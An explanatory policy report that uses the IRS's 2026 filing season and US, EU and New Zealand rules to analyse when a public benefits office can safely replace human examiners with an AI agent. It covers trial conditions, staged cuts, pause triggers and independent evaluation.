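The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, had about 102,000 employees before the 2025 tax filing season and roughly 74,000 when the 2026 season began, a fall of 27%. In the meantime it had to update its forms and computers for more than 100 changes to the tax code, and seven people served as commissioner or acting commissioner during 2025. Many expected the 2026 season to go badly.

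Most taxpayers noticed nothing unusual, according to the *National Taxpayer Advocate Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS. The telephone call figures are from the IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026).

| Filing season | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual returns processed | 138.1 million | 138.6 million |
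| Refunds issued | 86.0 million | 90.4 million |
| Calls received | 50.2 million | 48.1 million |
| Calls answered by staff | 12.4 million (25%) | 9.9 million (21%) |
| Average time on hold | 8 minutes | 14 minutes |

The taxpayer advocate, Erin Collins, credits the refunds mostly to years of improvement in the agency's computer systems. About 98% of returns arrived electronically, and ordinary software processed most of them from start to finish. Stable management in the unit that runs the filing season also helped. A large cut in staff therefore need not harm work that software already does. This should encourage governments that want to automate more, although the IRS took many years to build up its systems.

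The agency held up more than 14 million returns for checks, about one in ten. Most of these delays were short, but about 1.1 million taxpayers waited beyond the normal time for their refund, for an average of five and a half weeks. Staff answered only 31% of the 3.4 million calls from people who couldn't pay their tax bill in full, after an average of 45 minutes on hold. They answered 19% of the 2.4 million calls to the line for people whose returns the agency had stopped on suspicion of identity theft.

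A manager who looked only at the number of returns could easily have missed these people. If software completes nine returns out of ten, staff already spend nearly all their time on the tenth, so cutting a quarter of the staff mostly affects that work. The agency's headline measure also made its service look better than it was, much as Social Security's did. The agency reported a 73% "level of service" on its main phone lines, but this measure leaves out its other lines, automated replies and callers who hang up before they join the queue.

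Some of the trouble had causes other than the staff cuts. Victims of identity theft waited about 20 months for the agency to settle their cases, but they had waited about 19 months in 2023, when it had far more staff. A presidential order to phase out paper cheques delayed refunds for people without bank accounts. The agency had also decided to answer fewer calls on its main lines so that employees could work through letters, as Collins herself had recommended. In earlier years, phone staff had spent up to 34% of their time waiting for a call. That decision can't fully explain the poor service, because it did not affect the lines with the worst results. Loss of staff is a more likely reason for the results on those lines, but it is hard to be sure without the 2025 figures for each line.

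The agency evidently thought it had too few people answering the phones. According to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*, which summarises a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, 7,512 contact representatives left, about 28% of the total. The agency then recruited 2,238, some from its own staff. In February 2026 it also moved 1,173 employees, without asking them, from other units to the service that answers taxpayers' calls and letters. The transfers were supposed to last 120 days, but the agency extended most of them by another 120.

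The inspector general's staff listened to 200 calls from spring 2025, when many of the departing employees were still at work. Callers generally got correct and polite answers, but the auditors judged that 52 of the calls (26%) fell short of good service in some way. An AI system for these lines should have to at least match that record. Staff still answered 12.4 million calls in the 2025 filing season, even though taxpayers used the agency's chatbots and voice bots 25 million times.

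### Losing the people who could test the software

The cuts at the tax agency also affected the employees who understood its AI. A March 2026 audit, described by The Washington Times, found that the office that buys AI tools had lost 40% of its staff. The chief technology officer had suspended 10 of 11 projects after half of the team left, and the research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. Some left at such short notice that the agency no longer knew whether their projects were running, paused or cancelled. Fewer tax audits meant less data for training new models.

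Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) describes the same pattern across the federal government. Agencies had hired many of their AI specialists since late 2023, and those recent hires were often still on probation and easy to dismiss when the cuts began. The article also argues that officials who hear about AI mainly as a way to reduce staff may quietly block trials of it. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it is plausible. The benefits office needs its examiners' help at every stage of testing, and they have little reason to give it if they expect to lose their jobs as soon as the agent passes.

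An offer of voluntary redundancy can do similar damage without anyone intending it. If the benefits office offered all 100 examiners a year's pay to leave, the first to accept might well be senior examiners close to retirement and those with computer skills in demand elsewhere. The office would then have fewer people who could tell whether the agent's decisions were right.

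## Deciding on cuts and keeping them reversible

The trial results suggest that the benefits office could manage with 31 fewer examiners, but the office still has to decide whether the agent is good enough. By then, managers will have defended the project for two years, and the finance ministry may already have spent the expected savings. The office will find it easier to decide honestly if it wrote down what would count as good enough before the trial began.

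### Conditions set before the trial

| Condition | Limit for the benefits office | If the agent misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | At most 1 percentage point more errors than examiners, and half a point more wrong refusals | Examiners approve its decisions, or at least its refusals |
| Groups of claimants | In no group more than 3 points worse than examiners are with the same group | Examiners keep that group's claims |
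| Results for claimants | No clear rise in people who give up, get in touch again or wait over 60 days, even in the busiest weeks | No cuts until the office has fixed the cause |
| Staffing | Enough examiners left if the three most important assumptions each turn out 10% worse | Fewer cuts |
| Law | A written opinion that the agent may make each type of decision | An official makes those decisions |

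The agent has to meet all five requirements. If the office combined them into one score, a large saving could make up for wrong refusals. A result that is too uncertain to judge should count as a failure. Otherwise the agent could pass the fairness requirement because the office tested too few people with poor English.

The staffing condition is expensive because the office must plan for 83 examiners and so can cut only 17 posts at first. Those posts cost €1.02 million a year. After paying the supplier and the two specialists who look after the agent, the office saves only €260,000 a year, compared with €1.1 million if it cut all 31 posts. The office can rely only on the smaller figure, which a finance ministry will not like.

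### Replace, assist or stop

Suppose the agent gets 4.2% of its claims wrong, examiners get 4.0% of comparable claims wrong, and the agent meets the other limits too. The office then cuts 17 posts and decides about the other 14 later.

Now suppose the agent wrongly refuses 2.5% of claims and examiners 1.5%. The agent's rate is above the limit, but examiners who check its proposals bring wrong refusals back to 1.5% and need 24 minutes for a routine claim instead of 30. Used as an assistant in this way, the agent saves 16,000 hours a year, the time of ten examiners. At €4 a claim, the supplier would charge €640,000, while the office would save €600,000 in salaries. The office should ask for a lower price, unless it is willing to pay the extra €40,000 for shorter queues. It could also let the agent grant claims by itself and send every refusal to an examiner, if overpayments stay within their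 limit.

In a third case, the office should stop the trial because examiners make more mistakes with the agent than without it, or because 5% of the agent's claimants give up, compared with 3% of the examiners', and clearer letters don't help. Managers who have spent €2 million on a trial will be tempted to extend it, so the rule should include a date after which any extension needs fresh approval. That money is spent whether or not the trial continues, and the office keeps its stored claims and human baseline for testing the next product.

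### What the rules require today

American, European and New Zealand rules on automated benefit decisions all include some checks before a system goes live, though the main European duties don't apply yet. None requires an agency to prove that a system can do a job before cutting the staff who do it.

US federal agencies must follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) also known as M-25-21. The memo classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on, for example, someone's rights or access to government services. It presumes that AI used to decide on federal benefits is high-impact. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it, compare its expected benefit with the existing process and summarise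 the direct costs and any expected savings. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews this assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Since April 2026, agencies have had to stop using systems that don't comply.

Agencies have several ways around this. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", though the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons. The memo doesn't count software that only follows rules written by people as AI, so it might not cover income averaging like Robodebt's. If a supplier keeps its model secret, the agency may give the supplier its test data and let it report the results, which would spoil a set of locked claims.

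Small pilots are exempt too, if people can opt out where possible. Opting out could ruin a random comparison if only the claimants assigned to the agent had that choice. The office can avoid this by asking everyone before the lottery whether they want to take part, although the results would then cover only people who agreed.

The larger gap is that the memo's duties begin when an agency wants to use AI, so an agency could dismiss half its examiners, test the software afterwards and still comply.

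The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For a system already in service by then, the duties begin only when its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months would probably lose this grace period early.

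One postponed duty requires a public body to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the body must describe how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. It must then notify the supervisory authority. The provision contains no maximum error rate and no question about staffing. But if an office later cut the examiners who oversee the agent, it would have to update its description of human oversight.

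The first Dutch savings are due in 2027, so departments could cut posts before these duties apply. European data protection law already limits fully automated decisions.

New Zealand's parliament used urgency to pass a law on automated welfare decisions at the end of May 2026. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Social Development may now approve an automated system to make "any decision" under the provisions the law covers. The ministry said it would not use generative AI. Its public explanation, Work and Income's *Modernising our processes*, describes only decisions that follow clear criteria and need no discretion.

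The ministry's own standard is looser than that. The version in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) covers patterns found by machine learning, and allows automated discretionary decisions once the responsible manager has dealt with the legal risks or accepted them. Before automating a decision, the ministry must assess accuracy and bias and agree how it will pay for monitoring. But the standard has no error limit and does not cover staff numbers.

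If monitoring finds a fault that the ministry cannot fix quickly, the standard's other remedy is to bring people back into the process. People must also decide every appeal. An agency that has already let go of its experienced staff would have trouble doing either.

In the Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), officials answered "no" when asked whether any public review or evaluation had informed the bill. They expected automation to reduce the burden on frontline staff but didn't estimate how many hours it would save. They expected only one part of the bill to save money, about NZ$20.5 million over five years. That part removes children from a caregiver's benefit at 18 unless the caregiver confirms that they are still dependent and in education. The savings seem to come from lower payments, so they aren't evidence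 that software can replace staff. According to CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026), the Human Rights Commission warned that skipping the select committee had removed a critical test of the safeguards.

One of the first uses, set out in another New Zealand Gazette notice dated 1 July, is for yearly reviews of two benefits for people who care for other people's children. The system continues the payment if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the carer doesn't respond in time. Michigan's system also ruled against people who didn't respond. New Zealand's is much milder, because carers should get at least 20 working days' notice by a channel they choose, and the result is a suspension rather than a finding of fraud. The ministry should nevertheless measure how many suspended carers were still entitled to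 the money.

*Government Reorganization* (2018), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), comes closest to the missing requirement, though it predates all of these rules and does not mention AI. It lists questions that Congress can use to judge plans to reform agencies. It advises agencies to plan their workforce before they cut staff, so that they don't end up short of skills and paying for overtime and contractors. Agencies should also be able to show what evidence supports the reform, how they will keep services running and whether they have involved employees and unions. But an agency with poor answers can still go ahead. GAO applied nine of the 58 questions to the Public Buildings Service only after the service had lost 45% of its staff.

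To close this gap, a government could add one sentence to its budget rules saying that no agency may book savings from posts replaced by AI until it has published trial results for that job.

### Cutting posts in steps

Suppose eight of the 100 examiners retire or resign in a normal year. About 12 will leave during the 18-month live trial. The office can replace them with people on fixed-term contracts, which keeps the trial fully staffed. If the agent passes, the office lets those contracts end and leaves the next five vacancies unfilled. It reaches 83 examiners within about eight months, without dismissing anyone on a permanent contract.

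This puts the risk on the temporary examiners, who need training for jobs that may not last. The office also can't choose who leaves, so it may lose its only expert on self-employed claimants and have to retrain someone. Voluntary redundancy has the same problem. GAO's questions include whether an agency has tied such offers to what it will need later. Here, that would mean having the right to refuse redundancy to examiners whose skills are scarce.

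With 83 examiners, the office has 14 more than it expects to need. It should keep all 83 through at least one busy season, then let the number fall towards 69 if the agent still meets the limits. Meanwhile, the spare examiners can work through old claims, re-decide refusals that nobody appealed and test new versions of the agent.

The office should keep giving examiners a random 5% of the claims that the agent could decide. These 6,000 claims take 3,000 hours a year, the work of almost two people. Deciding them keeps examiners in practice and lets the office measure whether human error rates have changed, so it doesn't compare the agent with a baseline from 2027.

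### When to pause and how to work without the agent

The random checks can also trigger a pause. If examiners check 500 of the agent's claims a month, they should find about 25 errors at a 5% error rate, the highest the margin allows. The office could halt further cuts if examiners find 40 errors in one month or 95 in a quarter. An agent at the 5% limit would rarely reach either number by chance. If its error rate rose to 8%, it would have about an even chance of reaching 40 in any month and would almost certainly reach 95 within a quarter.

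If a more serious fault occurs, such as one that wrongly stops people's only income, examiners should take back the affected type of claim the same day.

Examiners can take back only as much work as they have time for. The agent completes about 10,000 claims a month, which would take examiners 5,000 hours. The 14 spare examiners have about 1,870 hours a month, enough for about 3,700 claims. If the agent were down for a month, more than 6,000 claims would wait even with the spare examiners, and nearly all 10,000 would wait without them.

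The office needs to decide beforehand which claims to process first, presumably those from people with no other income, and find out whether the law lets it make provisional payments to the other claimants. It also needs a way to open files and issue payments without the agent. Having examiners work without the agent on one ordinary day a year would show whether they can still do this.

The contract affects how easily the office can pause. If it guarantees the supplier payment for 160,000 claims a year, the office would pay €160,000 during a three-month pause for claims the agent doesn't process, so it should refuse to guarantee a minimum volume. The contract should name the underlying model, require at least six months' notice before the supplier withdraws it, and let the office return to the previous version if an update goes wrong. OMB also recommends terms that prevent dependence on one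 supplier and stop the supplier from training its commercial products on government data without permission. For the benefits office, that means owning the agent's instructions, its records and the corrections examiners made.

### Spare staff or rehiring

Keeping 14 spare examiners for a year costs €840,000. Suppose the office lets them go instead and then finds it needs them. Redundancy payments of €20,000 each and €25,000 to recruit and train each successor come to €630,000. While the successors train for a year, the remaining staff have to cover 22,400 hours. At one and a half times normal pay, that costs €1.26 million, for a total of €1.89 million. Keeping the reserve saves money if

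p × 1.89 > 0.84

where p is the chance that the office will need those examiners. That requires a p above 44%. After a good trial, the chance is probably lower, so on money alone the office might do better to cut all 31 posts at once.

However, the calculation assumes that people will work the overtime. Each of the 69 remaining workers would have to work 325 extra hours over the year, a fifth more than usual. If nobody worked overtime and the whole shortage fell on complex claims, about 13,600 complex claims would still be undecided at the end of the year. The office's budget doesn't include claimants' losses from the delay.

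Letting the reserve shrink as people leave also costs less than the €840,000. At eight departures a year, the 14 posts disappear in 21 months. Salaries over that period total €735,000, but the office saves €280,000 in redundancy payments, so the extra cost is €455,000. That seems a reasonable price to avoid rebuilding the team, at least when the work takes a year to learn. An office that can train a replacement in two weeks needs a much smaller reserve.

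### Who should judge the evidence

Everyone close to the decision has something to gain from it. The supplier wants the contract, and the minister may have already announced the savings. A manager may want to please the minister or keep a large department.

New Zealand's largest trade union, the PSA, argued in *Government Cuts* (2026) that no country has evidence that AI can replace public sector workers on the scale of the government's planned 8,700 job cuts. The union is probably right about the evidence, but it wants to protect jobs and would have opposed the cuts anyway. It welcomes AI that makes its members more productive, which is also the use that threatens the fewest of their jobs.

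Existing rules leave most of the judgement inside the agency. OMB's independent reviewer works for the agency whose system is under review. In New Zealand, the manager accountable for the automated process accepts the remaining risk. The ministry must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission about its standard, according to the New Zealand Government's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, but it approves the standard itself. European public bodies will have to notify an authority of their assessment rather than ask for permission. Employers there will also have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of the AI Act, but this gives unions no say over the result.

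It would be better to separate the measurement from the decision. A statistics office or another benefits agency could draw the sample of claims, hold the correct answers and publish whether the agent met each condition. The supplier and the union could inspect the method and a sample of the errors (with names removed) and publish their objections, but neither could change a score. The national audit office could check that the testers followed the plan, but it shouldn't run the test itself, because it may later have to audit the decision.

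A minister, not a statistician, would still decide whether to cut posts. How many wrong refusals a country accepts in return for lower costs is a political question, and voters can remove a minister. If the minister cuts posts after the agent has failed to meet a condition, they should explain why to parliament in writing before the examiners are given redundancy notices.

### Testing when models change every few months

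Some officials will object that such a long trial makes no sense when models change so often. That objection is fair for a writing assistant, because an office can introduce one after a short test and withdraw it without much harm.

Most of the work in the first test doesn't depend on the model. The job inventory, the correct answers, the examiners' error rates and the legal opinion remain useful when a new version arrives, as long as the rules and the work stay much the same. The office then has to repeat only the overnight run on stored claims and the short shadow run. OMB requires agencies to plan a reassessment after any "significant modification", meaning one that makes earlier evaluations misleading. An office can hardly tell whether an update is significant in this sense until it has run the new version on the stored claims.

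Waiting three months for these checks would lose the office relatively little staff time. Suppose the new version could complete another 8,000 routine claims a year, saving about 4,400 hours after checks and corrections. A three-month delay would then lose 1,100 hours, well under a year's work for one employee. If the office instead installed the new version immediately and it raised the agent's error rate by one percentage point, 300 more claimants would get a wrong decision in those three months. Correcting those decisions would take 900 hours, most of the time the office had hoped to save by not waiting.

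Some parts of the trial will stay slow however quickly AI improves, because the busiest weeks come once a year and claimants need time to appeal. The office can reverse a bad software update within a day, but redundancies take longer to reverse because examiners who leave take years of experience with them.
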